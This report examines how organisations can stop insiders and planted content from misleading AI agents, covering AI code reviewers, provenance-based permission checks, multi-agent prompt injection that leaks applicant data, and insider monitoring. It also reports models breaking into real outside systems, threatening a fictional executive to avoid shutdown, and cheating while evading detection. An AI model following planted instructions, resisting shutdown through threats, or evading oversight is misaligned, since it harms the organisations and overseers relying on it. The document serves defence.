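An AI reviewer can look at every change, even when people can't. Chen and colleagues tested whether such reviewers block flawed changes for the right reason. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial product, blocked 24 of 31 changes that contained a security flaw, but it identified the flaw in only 16 of those. In the other eight it objected to something else, and a developer who fixed only what it reported would have left the flaw in place. It identified none of the seven flaws for which the evidence was outside the changed files.

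The 31 flaws came from the histories of real projects and were presumably honest mistakes, so they don't show how well a reviewer catches flaws that someone is trying to hide. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested six AI review systems on deliberate attacks. The systems caught 42% to 79% of harmful changes submitted whole, and fewer when ordinary work surrounded the changes.

AI reviewers are much better at noticing when a change removes a security protection than when it fails to add one. Chen and colleagues built a reviewer, PRGuard, that proposes a possible flaw and then looks for evidence of it elsewhere in the code. They gave it 37 changes that visibly removed a protection. It identified the flaw in all 37 with either of two underlying models, though it did not block every change. In seven other cases, an incomplete repair left out a protection it should have added, and PRGuard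 identified only three of those flaws.

One old manipulation may therefore become easier to catch. The IT manager in CERT's files turned off a notice to his agency's security office. To a reviewer, that change would have looked much like the 37 deletions, and an AI reviewer could now read every such change at little expense. The ranking is still partly inference, because PRGuard's cases removed recognised protections, and a reviewer might not realise that the notice was one. The manager could also release code himself, so a review would have helped only if the release system had blocked the change until the review was done.

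### Do agents merely expose old faults?

A sceptic could argue that agents add only speed to the danger. On this view, the payments page was always part of the production system, and letting an intern edit it without approval was always a mistake. Hardy's compiler had the same problem half a century ago. Much of the evidence on remedies supports the sceptic. Even with the same models, a read-only connection would have stopped the insider in *Oracle Poisoning*, and a narrower access token would have kept a stranger's prompt out of Amazon's coding assistant.

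Liu and colleagues disagree about the cause, arguing that the fault is in the assistants, which can't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. They are right about planted instructions, but an assistant that made this distinction perfectly would still treat false information as true.

The danger has increased, though the sceptic is right about where to make repairs. The engineer who used to enter the figure by hand was a control, and a company that removes that control takes on more risk even if nobody's access changes.

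A more hopeful argument is that cheap review favours defenders, because a small team that could never afford a security specialist to read every change can afford a model. When Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard on past changes to widely used software, it found twelve previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in five projects, and they confirmed each vulnerability with a working demonstration. People presumably had the chance to spot these flaws but missed them.

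PRGuard also blocked four or five of 50 harmless changes, depending on the model. At that rate, a team that merges 500 changes a week would get 40 to 50 false alarms. The rate might be lower on ordinary work, because the harmless changes were all security fixes and so touched sensitive code. Melo and colleagues gave the attacker one attempt at each change, but a malicious employee can normally read a reviewer's objections, adapt the change and resubmit it.

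Defenders also have this advantage only in code. Companies already send code through review, so they can easily add an automated reviewer, but few of them review edits to wikis, tickets or internal databases, where agents add most to the danger of false facts. A company could require approval for edits to the few pages that its agents act on, though this would slow the staff who maintain those pages.

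## How can a system trace and limit whose words an agent acts on?

A company could leave the pages its agents use open to edits without approving each one, and check permissions when an agent is about to act. Software would look up who wrote the material the agent had read and whether those people had the right to cause the action. Permission systems usually check only the account behind the request, which is either the agent's own or that of the person who started the agent.

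### Whose permission counts?

In the wiki example, the release engineer who starts the agent and the agent itself both pass the permission check, because both are allowed to release the payments service. The intern who cut the waiting time from thirty seconds to three isn't allowed to release it, but nothing in the process checks the intern's permissions.

The definition of a confused deputy in Siu and colleagues' framework leaves the same gap. The framework represents permissions as a set *R* of pairs, where (*x*, *y*) means that *x* may access or influence *y*. A confused-deputy attack occurs when an agent acts on a target and

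(user, target) ∉ *R*, but (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

In other words, the agent has a permission that the person making the request lacks. Their example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent can read the personnel database. The wiki case doesn't qualify because the user, the release engineer, has the permission.

Another condition in the framework, data isolation, could catch the intern's edit. It requires every source of the information an agent sends to have permission to influence the destination. The pair (intern, payments service) is not in *R*, so the release would fail. But the check depends on a function that traces each piece of information to its source, which Siu and colleagues specify as an ideal for real systems to approximate.

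A stricter definition, from Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, is built around the people who influence an action. An action *a* at time *t* escalates privilege if

there is a principal *u* in *I*(*a*) for whom *P*ₜ(*u*, *a*) is false.

Here *I*(*a*) is the set of principals whose information influenced action *a*, and *P*ₜ(*u*, *a*) means that principal *u* has permission for *a* at time *t*. An agent may therefore take an action only if everyone who influenced it had permission to take it themselves. This covers the salary request, because the person asking is one of the influences. It also covers the wiki page, because the intern's edit counts as an influence whether it is a planted instruction, a planted fact or an accurate correction.

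The definition resembles a rule from the 1970s, under which a program that reads less trustworthy data becomes less trusted. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's method keeps the names of the people involved instead of a single trust level, so each person can be looked up in the organisation's existing permission system without a new set of labels.

They also prove that no defence can make this check from the text alone. Suppose an agent reads the same words in two runs, but the author had permission for the resulting action in only one. A defence that examines only the words and the user's request must give the same answer both times, so it is wrong in one of them. A better model would not help, because the missing information is the author's identity.

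### The intern's edit, step by step

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also use the name Conflux for the defence they built on this definition. The defence would handle the wiki page as follows.

1. The intern saves the new figure, and the wiki records the intern as one of the page's authors.
2. The release engineer asks the agent to apply the settings on the page. The system starts a list of everyone who has influenced the job, beginning with the engineer.
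3. The agent fetches the page, and the system adds all its authors to the list. If any material has no known author, the system blocks the action.
4. The model proposes a release with a three-second waiting time. It may have summarised or reworded the page, but the list stays the same.
5. Software outside the model looks up whether each person on the list may release the payments service. The intern may not, so the software blocks the release.
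6. If everyone had permission, the system would issue a certificate for that exact release, then check the certificate against current permissions just before the release went ahead.

The software doesn't judge whether three seconds is a sensible figure, so it can stop a planted fact without knowing the right value. But it would also block the release if the intern had corrected a wrong figure, or had only fixed a spelling mistake elsewhere on the page. Recording an author for each line would keep an unrelated spelling fix from blocking the release, but it would make deletions harder to trace, because a deleted line leaves no text to attribute. This matters because deletions can also do harm, as when one of the IT managers in CERT's files removed a line.

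Copying can also hide an author. If a senior engineer pastes the intern's figure into a release ticket, the ticket may record only the senior engineer. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore assume that a document's recorded authors include everyone who wrote its sources. Software can keep such a record when an agent does the copying, but hardly when a person reads a number on one screen and types it on another. The senior engineer has arguably vouched for the figure by copying it, though people often copy figures without checking them.

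When a system limits an agent's permissions according to whose text it has read, each new author can only reduce what the agent may do. The agent can therefore avoid some refusals by finishing a release before it opens an unrelated ticket from an intern. This doesn't help when the release needs something the intern wrote.

### When a second agent takes over

The list is useful only if it is kept when one agent hands a task to another. In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, a finance agent made a payment requested in a message in the user's inbox. The finance agent received neither the read-only limit on the first agent's job nor the origin of the request, so the payment service could not check either.

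Checking the user's permissions might not have prevented the payment, since someone who handles invoices may well have the right to pay them. Under Conflux's rule, the sender of the message would also be on the list, and an outside sender has no right to order payments. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof does not cover agents that delegate work to one another.

Surapani and colleagues recommend narrowing an agent's authority at each handover. One way is to use a *macaroon*, an access token that lets its holder add restrictions, such as a single task, a time limit or a permitted recipient. If the first agent had added a read-only restriction, the payment service could have rejected the payment. This works only if the service can interpret the restriction, and there is no common vocabulary for describing a task precisely.

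*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that protecting each agent separately is not enough. The paper uses CaMeL, a design that splits an agent between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program of steps, while a second model processes untrusted text but cannot choose actions.

The researchers asked three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent read the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent passed the summary to a third agent, which sent messages. The planted instruction never reached the first two agents' planning models. But the messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator, including the summary, as its user's request, and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

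One proposed remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels and record where the data came from. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is tiny, so the constructed attack is better evidence that the channels are needed. The agents completed somewhat less work with the separate channels, but the loss was modest for the most capable models.

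CaMeL's fixed plan gives less protection against false facts. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested a case in which a homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. CaMeL planned the right steps but used the attacker's ID, which gave the attacker access. An agent that takes a waiting time from a wiki page could go wrong in the same way. CaMeL can also enforce rules about where a value may come from, but someone has to write those rules.

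### Mandatory rules for agents

Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which central rules determine where information may go and individual programs cannot override them. It labels every tool, agent and document database. A tool's labels include whether it reads or changes things, how much harm it could do and whether its output is trustworthy. In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

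As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of the information passing between them. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its rules. One rule blocks any path from an unverified database to a tool that could do more than minor harm, however many agents lie between them.

SEAgent stopped every attack in two standard collections. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, office work and messaging, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent. The researchers extended InjecAgent with attacks hidden in retrieved documents, which succeeded about 50% to 80% of the time without a defence. The perfect scores depend on accurate labels and on rules the researchers wrote for these kinds of attack. The researchers tested the confused deputy only as a case study, in which SEAgent blocked an unverified search agent's request for a smart-lock agent to open a front door.

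The system rarely blocked legitimate work. On everyday tasks adapted from the API-Bank benchmark, it raised two false alarms, or 5.13% of the tasks that needed at least three tools. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues point out that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would have prevented both alarms. That label would also have let through a false fact planted there, since anyone can edit Wikipedia.

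A company would face the same choice with its own wiki. If it labels the wiki as trusted, the agent applies the intern's figure. If it labels the wiki as unverified, the agent cannot release anything after reading it, even when only release engineers wrote the page. SEAgent's labels describe databases and tools, so they can't distinguish between two authors of the same wiki.

SEAgent took less than a hundredth of a second on average to check its rules. Most of the overhead came from a component that clears an agent's memory after each exchange and uses a model to retrieve what the agent needs later. On short tasks, the component increased token use by about a third and the average time from around 2 seconds to between 3 and 6. In longer conversations among several agents, SEAgent used 32% to 39% fewer tokens than the undefended system. The researchers had turned off the rules for that test,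 so it doesn't measure how much legitimate work the rules would block.

### How well does Conflux work?

There is much less evidence for Conflux. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt mainly tested small mathematical models of it, using a program that tries every sequence of actions up to a limit. The program found no violations in five small configurations. Larger configurations quickly became unmanageable, and the program finished even the shorter search in only three of twelve generated environments.

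The paper's most useful test compares three ways of deciding whose permissions to check. Of its 351 artificial cases, 208 are tasks the system could safely complete and 48 are vulnerable to an attack. The system should block the other 95.

| Whose permissions the system checks | Average number of principals | Vulnerable cases left open | Safe tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the requester | 1.00 | 48 of 48 | 0 of 208 |
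| Everyone who might have written the content | 8.62 | 0 of 48 | 35 of 208 |
| Everyone who did write it, from authenticated records | 3.08 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 208 |

The researchers included the requester-only check as a deliberate bad example, so its complete failure is unsurprising. Comparing the two stricter checks is more informative. The check that guessed who wrote each piece of text blocked 17% of the safe tasks, while the one that used accurate records blocked none of them and let no attacks through.

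This test used no language model, and the researchers' runs with live agents covered only reading. Conflux has therefore not yet been tested on stopping a live agent from doing something harmful. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt do not report a running cost or claim anything about how much useful work an agent would complete. They call accurate provenance their most contestable assumption.

### Counting too much or too little

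A wiki can record exactly who wrote a page, but it is much harder to establish which of the text an agent read influenced its actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as an open problem and concludes that, for now, a system must assume a model's output depends on everything in its input.

That assumption quickly becomes unworkable under a rule that everyone must have permission. If each author has permission for an action with probability *q*, independently of the others, then the chance that all *n* authors have it is

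*q*ⁿ.

If an agent may take an action only when every author it has read may take it, an agent that reads tickets all day would soon have no permissions left. Suppose nine in ten of the people who write a company's documents may release a service, which is a generous estimate. An agent that has read the work of 20 of these writers could make the release only 12% of the time.

Security researchers call this *label creep*. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examines how far better design can reduce it, using more than 9,000 simulated tasks with no language model involved. Some steps in each task introduced a sensitive label, which spread to every agent that received the labelled information. The study used the share of steps that carried the label as a stand-in for the work a strict system might block.

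The label spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries. With 20 steps, four of which introduced the label, sending everything through a central agent made the labelled share about 5 percentage points higher than in the ideal arrangement. Dividing the work among more agents also reduced the spread, as did keeping the sensitive steps with a few of them. But more agents meant more connections to monitor, and no arrangement stopped the spread. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a safe way to remove labels.

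A person can remove a label by vouching for the material. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) gives the example of an email that lists ten tasks. The user can approve each action separately or endorse the email once, which makes the agent treat it as trusted. If an engineer had to endorse the wiki page, someone would again read it before the agent acted on it. But one endorsement would cover every figure on the page, so it protects the company only if the engineer reads closely.

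Kolluri and colleagues also dispute the usual estimate of how much strict tracking hinders agents. In earlier tests, it reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by up to 30%. They argue that those tests compared a tracked agent working alone with an undefended agent that, in practice, would need a person to approve its risky actions. When they counted approvals, basic tracking reduced them by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. An agent that planned around the rules needed even fewer. They assumed that a person would approve every request on a successful task, so their figures measure how often people are interrupted, not how well people judge the requests.

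Instead of counting everything, a system can estimate influence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method that finds the messages that affected a model's response and regenerates the response from those alone. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly each passage changes the model's output. A company would still have to decide how much influence to allow.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of such estimates. Its program, NeuroTaint, looks for similar words or meanings in what an agent read and what it then did. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have acted the same way with the text replaced by something neutral. In 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint missed 13 of 200 real influences and raised false alarms in 16 of the 200 scenarios without one. An older method missed 92 and raised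 106 false alarms.

Most of the misses involved text that agents had reworded repeatedly or stored and used later. The 6.5% miss rate comes from fixed scenarios, and an insider who can try several wordings might evade detection more often. NeuroTaint runs after the agent has finished and adds about a quarter of a second per unit of work audited. In its present form, it could therefore help explain a bad release but not prevent one. Replacing the wiki page with neutral text would show only that the page influenced the agent, so an investigator would still need the page's history to find the intern.

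Methods that compare content also have difficulty when an agent acts. *AGATE* (2026), a defence that checks both permission and the origin of material, had difficulty when agents rewrote values and when legitimate work reused existing content.

### Simpler measures

A company can avoid much of this tracking by limiting who can write the material its agents rely on. If each request to the database in *Oracle Poisoning* had included the user's identity, the database could have refused changes from people with no reason to make them. If nobody needs to edit the database by hand, a read-only connection is even simpler.

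For the payments service, the company could move the default settings from the wiki to a table that only people with release rights can change. Everyone who can write a setting would then have permission to release it, so the company would satisfy Conflux's rule without tracing authors. The intern could still suggest a correction, but someone with release rights would have to enter it. The agent would also have to read the settings only from that table, because someone without release rights may have written the figures on an old wiki page.

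Standing instructions, such as the configuration files that coding agents follow and prompts like the one someone at xAI changed, should require separate approval because each one affects many later jobs. Surapani and colleagues would also require a new approval when an agent gains a tool or a tool's description changes, since either can expand what the agent does without any change to its code. The system has to enforce these approvals, because people can otherwise bypass them, as happened with xAI's review. They would not cover the intern's figure, which is a setting rather than an instruction.

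Surapani and colleagues recommend getting fresh approval from the person whose authority the agent is using before any action that is hard to reverse, such as a payment, deletion or release. This protects that person if the agent is misled, but it doesn't stop them from approving an action that harms the company. Separation of duties requires a second person to sign off, and CERT's early cases suggest that this might have exposed the harmful changes in those cases before release.

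Surapani and colleagues want each approval request to show the exact action, its values and the sources that influenced it. For the payments release, the request could show that the waiting time is about to fall from thirty seconds to three and that the intern changed it yesterday. Imperfect tracing is much more useful here than in an automatic block, because an irrelevant name takes the approver only a few seconds to dismiss and doesn't stop the release. But people start to approve requests mechanically when they get too many.

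### An insider with permission

None of these measures reliably stops an insider who has permission to make the harmful change. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say that an adversary may use authority it already holds, and they leave collusion between two authorised people as a separate question. If the release engineer enters the three-second limit, everyone on Conflux's list has permission and the release goes ahead. The rule covers the kind of action, so someone allowed to change the limit can set it to any value that no other policy forbids.

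Database permissions and approvals for standing instructions would let the engineer's change through as well. Of the simpler measures, only a second person's sign-off prevents the engineer from acting alone. But that person must recognise that three seconds is too short, and the engineer probably knows more about the service and can offer a plausible reason for the change.

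## Which methods of monitoring insiders carry over?

A permission check will not stop a release engineer from entering a harmful setting that she is authorised to enter, so the company has to detect the problem another way. Organisations have six main methods: logging activity, comparing it with normal behaviour, watching for warning signs at work, auditing changes, planting decoys, and continuing to evaluate people who already have access. All six began as ways of monitoring people, but in an engineering pipeline each has to work on both the staff who edit content and the agents that read it, and a method that suits one may be nearly useless on the other.

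### Logging what people and agents do

A useful edit log records the account, the time, and the text before and after the change. Most wikis and code-hosting services already keep this information. Human reading is harder to record. A wiki can log that an engineer opened the payments page, but not whether she read the waiting time on it or how she interpreted it. An agent's software can save the exact text the agent received, every tool request it made and every result. If someone discovers that an intern entered a wrong waiting time, an investigator can search these records for every job in which an agent read it, which isn't possible for human readers.

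Even a complete log may not explain an agent's decision. Agents often write out their reasoning, but *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) warns that a model produces these explanations by statistical prediction, so they may not describe how it reached its conclusion. People's accounts of their own decisions have a similar weakness.

Someone also has to search the log, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how large that search can be. During security tests, Claude models had broken into real outside systems after being told they were in a simulation. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. It had used an agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Staff found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts to share with an outside evaluator.

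Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, a rate of about one incident per 120 million transcripts.

The wider search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many both searches missed. The reviewer was also a Claude model checking other Claude models, and models from the same developer tend to make similar mistakes. The search also had a great advantage because web addresses are easy to look for. The intern's edit contains nothing as easy to find, so a company could have a perfect log of it and still not know what to search for.

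### Comparison with normal behaviour

Monitoring software can build a profile of a person's usual activity, such as login hours and the number of files opened, and flag departures from it. For a new employee with no history, it can base the profile on other people in the same role.

Companies rarely share real logs of their staff's activity, so researchers mostly test insider-monitoring software on a synthetic dataset from CERT. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes how CERT and the company ExactData simulated records of logins, emails, web visits, files and removable drives for a fictional organisation, then added insiders who act out scripted crimes. One widely used version has 70 insiders among 1,000 employees, and a later, harder one has five among 4,000.

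Detection results on this dataset look good. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017) used the harder version, and its best model gave the insiders' activity an average anomaly score at about the 95.5th percentile. *Anomaly Detection for Insider Threats Using Unsupervised Ensembles* (Le and Zincir-Heywood, 2021) reported finding 60% of malicious insiders when analysts could examine 0.1% of the data, and all of them when they could examine just under 5%.

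In an organisation of 4,000, an insider at the 95.5th percentile on a given day would still have about 180 colleagues with more suspicious scores. The version with 70 insiders is also unrealistically favourable, since few companies have one malicious insider for every 14 employees. Simulated employees are probably more regular than real ones, who change projects, travel and work late before a deadline.

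In the dataset's scripted crimes, insiders copy files to removable drives, upload data to outside sites or install a program that records a supervisor's keystrokes. None of them makes a small change to a shared page. The dataset is therefore reasonable evidence about theft that involves unusual activity, but it offers almost no evidence about an intern who corrects a wiki in the middle of the afternoon, as interns normally do.

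Monitoring for departures from routine carries over to agents in part. An agent that sorts tickets has a narrower routine than most employees, so a sudden request for personnel files should stand out. But its routine changes whenever the company changes the agent's model, standing instructions or tools, and the software must then learn a new baseline. The method also misses an agent misled by a planted fact, because the agent still follows its usual routine of reading the page and releasing the settings.

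Comparing a new value with past values works better against that kind of edit. If the waiting time has stayed between 25 and 40 seconds for five years, a change to three seconds is odd, whoever makes it and whichever agent applies it. An insider can stay inside the usual range, but doing so also limits the harm.

### Two thousand false alarms

All these methods run into the base rate, meaning how common the thing searched for is among everything examined. Suppose a company's staff make 20,000 edits a day, and one edit in 100 days is malicious. A detector catches 90% of malicious edits and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. Over the 100 days it examines two million edits. It raises about

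2,000,000 × 0.001 = 2,000 false alarms,

for an expected 0.9 detections. The probability that any given alarm is real is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 2,000) ≈ 0.045%,

or about one in 2,200. That is 20 alarms a day. At ten minutes each, they would take more than three hours of somebody's day, and that person would see a real one only about once every 111 days. It is hard to believe that they would read the 2,000th alarm as carefully as the first.

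Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% adds a tenth of a detection on average and removes no false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the company would need to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 2.2 million.

Monitoring is much easier if the company checks only the edits, perhaps 200 a day, that feed high-impact agent actions such as releases and payments.

| Over 100 days | All edits | Edits that feed high-impact agent actions |
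|---|---|---|
| Edits checked | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| False alarms | About 2,000 | About 20 |
| Expected detections | 0.9 | 0.9, if the malicious edit is among them |
| Chance that an alarm is real | About 1 in 2,200 | About 1 in 23 |

With one false alarm every five days, a person could investigate each one properly. But the table assumes that the malicious edit is among the 200 selected. If there is only an even chance of that, expected detections fall to 0.45 and the chance that an alarm is real falls to about one in 45, which is still far better than when checking every edit. The narrower search gives more reliable alarms whenever the selected edits, which are 1% of the total, contain more than 1% of the malicious ones.

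An insider who knows which pages the company checks can edit others, but by assumption those pages don't feed the most harmful actions. The bigger danger is that the company's list of pages to check is wrong, for example because an engineer copies figures from an unlisted page onto a listed one.

The detector in this example is also better than most real ones. At the false-alarm rate that the AI code reviewer PRGuard had in its tests, even 200 edits a day would produce 16 to 20 false alarms. The rate may be lower for ordinary edits, but the example's 0.1% is still closer to a target than to what current tools achieve.

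### Audits of changes

An audit examines edits instead of the person's behaviour, so it can catch an insider who behaves normally. The base rate affects audits too. If only one edit is malicious, an auditor who reads a random 1% of edits has a 1% chance of reading it.

Agents make it easier to choose what to audit because their logs list what they read. An auditor can start with yesterday's releases and payments and trace each one back to the pages the agent read beforehand. As with approval requests, including an irrelevant page does little harm.

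The auditor can also rerun the agent several times with each version of the payments page to test whether the edit caused the change. If it did, the agent should propose thirty seconds with the old version and three seconds with the new one. Nobody can repeat an engineer's decision this way, because the engineer remembers the first occasion.

A fair audit still depends on getting the right value from another source. An auditor who knows no more about bank response times than the agent does will see a recent edit by an authorised member of staff and accept it. The people who know the right value are usually on the team that made the change, which may include the insider.

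### Warning signs at work

Employers have long looked for signs that a person is in trouble. They may check criminal records and debts before hiring, and may encourage colleagues to report worrying behaviour afterwards. Many of the insiders in CERT's case files were angry or in debt, but selection bias makes those files a poor guide to how many insiders show such signs.

Martin and Mercer, one of whom used to run the British government's centre for protective security, write that practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable predictors of insider risk. Traits such as narcissism and psychopathy are associated with only a slightly higher risk. If an employer treated people as suspects because of these traits, nearly all of them would be innocent.

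Knowing that someone is in debt or feels cheated of a promotion is very weak evidence that a particular edit was malicious. Such warning signs may still be worth acting on, because a manager who learns of them can offer help, which does no harm if the person was never a threat.

This method carries over to agents worst of all, because an agent has no debts, criminal record or missed promotion. Martin and Mercer suggest that a model's training data, country of origin and reputation among users might play a similar part. A company can reasonably ask a supplier about these, but they describe the model before the company starts using it, so they can't show that someone has just edited a page the agent relies on.

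Martin and Mercer also mention "prompt-rot", the gradual change in a system's behaviour as well-meaning developers keep modifying its prompts. A company can watch for this directly by recording every change to the agent's model, instructions, tools and sources. Keeping such a record has little in common with noticing that a colleague seems unhappy.

### Decoys

A decoy is a false document, record or credential with no legitimate use, so any use of it is a warning. Decoys raise few false alarms. Suppose an innocent employee opens a decoy by accident once a month, and the decoy would catch only three insiders in ten. Over 100 days with one insider present, the company would expect about 3.3 false alarms and 0.3 detections, so about one alarm in 12 would be real.

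The best-known recent example from a real company is in a lawsuit that Rippling, a payroll-software company, filed against its rival Deel in March 2025. Rippling accused Deel of running a spy in Rippling's Dublin office. Rippling had written to senior people at Deel claiming that an internal chat channel, which was actually unused, held embarrassing material about Deel. According to Rippling's complaint, the suspected employee searched for the channel within hours. He later said in a sworn statement that he had spied for Deel, which has denied wrongdoing.

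The trap worked because Rippling already had a suspect and a theory about who was giving him instructions. The trap was a good test of that theory because an ordinary employee had no reason to search for the channel. But one success is weak evidence of how often decoys work, because companies don't file lawsuits about decoys that insiders ignored.

Field experiments mostly involve strangers. For *Honey Sheets*, Lazarov, Onaolapo and Stringhini (2016) put false bank details in five online spreadsheets, posted the links on a public site, and recorded 165 visits in 72 days. Some visitors deleted account details or left insults and warnings in the sheets. Decoys can therefore record tampering as well as theft, but people who follow a leaked link are very different from a company's own staff.

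*Behavioral Study of Users When Interacting with Active Honeytokens* (Shabtai, Bercovitch and colleagues, 2016) studied people in a position closer to an insider's. Participants found it hard to tell automatically generated false records from real ones. To the researchers' surprise, telling participants that the database contained decoys didn't change how they behaved. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) had more than 130 professional security testers attack a network, and reported that decoys had the greatest effect when the attackers knew about them. The first study measured the temptation to misuse data, while the second measured progress through a network. Neither shows that announcing decoys would deter an employee.

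Decoys are unlikely to catch the intern's edit, because the intern knows which page the agents use and has no need to touch any other. They are better at catching someone who is still exploring, as Robert Hanssen was when he searched the FBI's files for signs of an investigation. Ana Montes kept to her own subject and would probably never have opened a decoy.

Agents create two further problems for decoys. An agent that searches a whole wiki may open a decoy for innocent reasons, so decoys lose the advantage of raising few false alarms. Worse, the agent may treat the decoy's contents as true and, for example, send a quotation based on a false price list meant to trap a thief. A company can avoid both problems by keeping decoys out of the material its agents search, but then the decoys won't catch an insider who explores by asking an agent. A false credential is safer than a false fact because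 it doesn't give access to anything, and an agent that tries an unfamiliar credential needs attention anyway.

Developers also use decoys to test the agents themselves. Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting the results of "honeypot" experiments, which give a model what looks like an unmonitored opportunity to act against its developer. Unlike a decoy left for an employee, such a test can run thousands of times. But a model may behave well because it recognises the test.

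### Evaluation after access is granted

Governments used to repeat a person's vetting every few years. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, point to the American government's newer practice of vetting its workforce continuously. They also cite its monitoring of user activity on all classified networks.

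Re-examining staff makes sense because, as Martin and Mercer note, most known insiders turned against their employer after joining. Regular reviews can also remove old permissions that staff accumulate as they change jobs. Questioning people again is much less reliable. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while spying for the Soviet Union, and Montes passed one too.

Agents are much better suited to repeated testing than people are. They don't tire, and a company can run the same test on a copy without disturbing live work. It could keep a private copy of its wiki, put wrong figures on some pages, and count how often its agents notice the errors before acting on them, which is what matters in the case of the intern's edit. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools, because an upgrade can suddenly change how the agents behave.

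Passing many tests proves less than it seems to. If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ *n*,

with 95% confidence. After 3,000 perfect tests, the agent might still fail once in 1,000 jobs. And the tests need to resemble the attack, which an insider can design after learning what the tests cover.

The same approach can test the monitors. Delaney and colleagues want AI developers to report what share of known bad behaviour their AI monitors catch and how often the monitors raise false alarms. They also suggest deliberately training models to misbehave to see whether the safeguards detect them. A company could run a simpler test for edits by having a trusted employee make harmless wrong changes and counting how many are caught. Without a measured catch rate, the company has no basis for the 90% in the base-rate calculation.

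Continuous monitoring of agents has wide support among specialists. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. A framework for managing agent risks that includes continuous monitoring ranked tenth in importance and fourth in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

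### Are AI models insiders too?

Several writers argue that organisations should treat the models themselves as insiders, not only as tools that an insider exploits.

Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and say the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". Human insiders differ in how deliberate their actions are, how far someone else directs them, how well they hide, when they became a threat, and what they can access. Martin and Mercer argue that all five characteristics also apply to AI. For example, an outsider can manipulate an agent just as they can manipulate an employee, and an agent might persuade a manager to give it more access by claiming it couldn't finish its work otherwise.

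Pistillo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from American security policy. Under the official definitions, an insider has authorised access and can use it to do harm, deliberately or by accident. Models now have such access on classified military networks, and models in experiments have sabotaged work, lied and tried to escape oversight. Most existing policies refer to "a person", so they may not cover a model that does the same things. Their memorandum recommends testing models under the conditions in which they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm when testing and monitoring fail.

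In the Lawfare article *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026), who studies intelligence history, treats an AI system as a counterintelligence problem only when it has trusted access, some discretion, and enough influence to shape what an institution believes, and its workings are hard to inspect. A wrong answer or security hole is not enough by itself. Graves would have an officer inside each agency review which data the AI agents accessed and which reports they influenced, then re-examine the agents periodically. If an agent proved unreliable, the officer would also work out which past judgements to reopen.

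That last task is the most useful addition for an engineering company. Correcting the payments page doesn't correct the releases, tickets and code that agents have already based on it. Someone has to find them, and the agents' logs make this possible.

The evidence that models turn against their organisations comes mainly from artificial settings. In the experiment Graves describes, Claude threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour in the laboratory doesn't mean a model will act the same way when deployed. Martin and Mercer also say their examples can be explained without an intention to deceive. The security-test incidents Anthropic disclosed are stronger evidence, because the models entered real systems.

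In one respect, defenders are better placed to monitor models than people. As Graves points out, an agency can't look inside an officer's mind, but researchers can study a model's training data, probe its internal activity and test copies of it. One new technique partly translates that activity into words. In one case it indicated that a model had cheated on a training task while considering how to avoid detection, which the model's visible answer didn't reveal.

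In other respects, the comparison with human insiders understates the risk. Employees have their own loyalties, so one can turn without the others doing so, whereas a hundred agents running on the same model may all have the same fault. Deterrence also fails, since an agent has no career or freedom to lose. Martin and Mercer aim deterrence at outsiders who might manipulate an AI system, which implies that it wouldn't work on the system itself.

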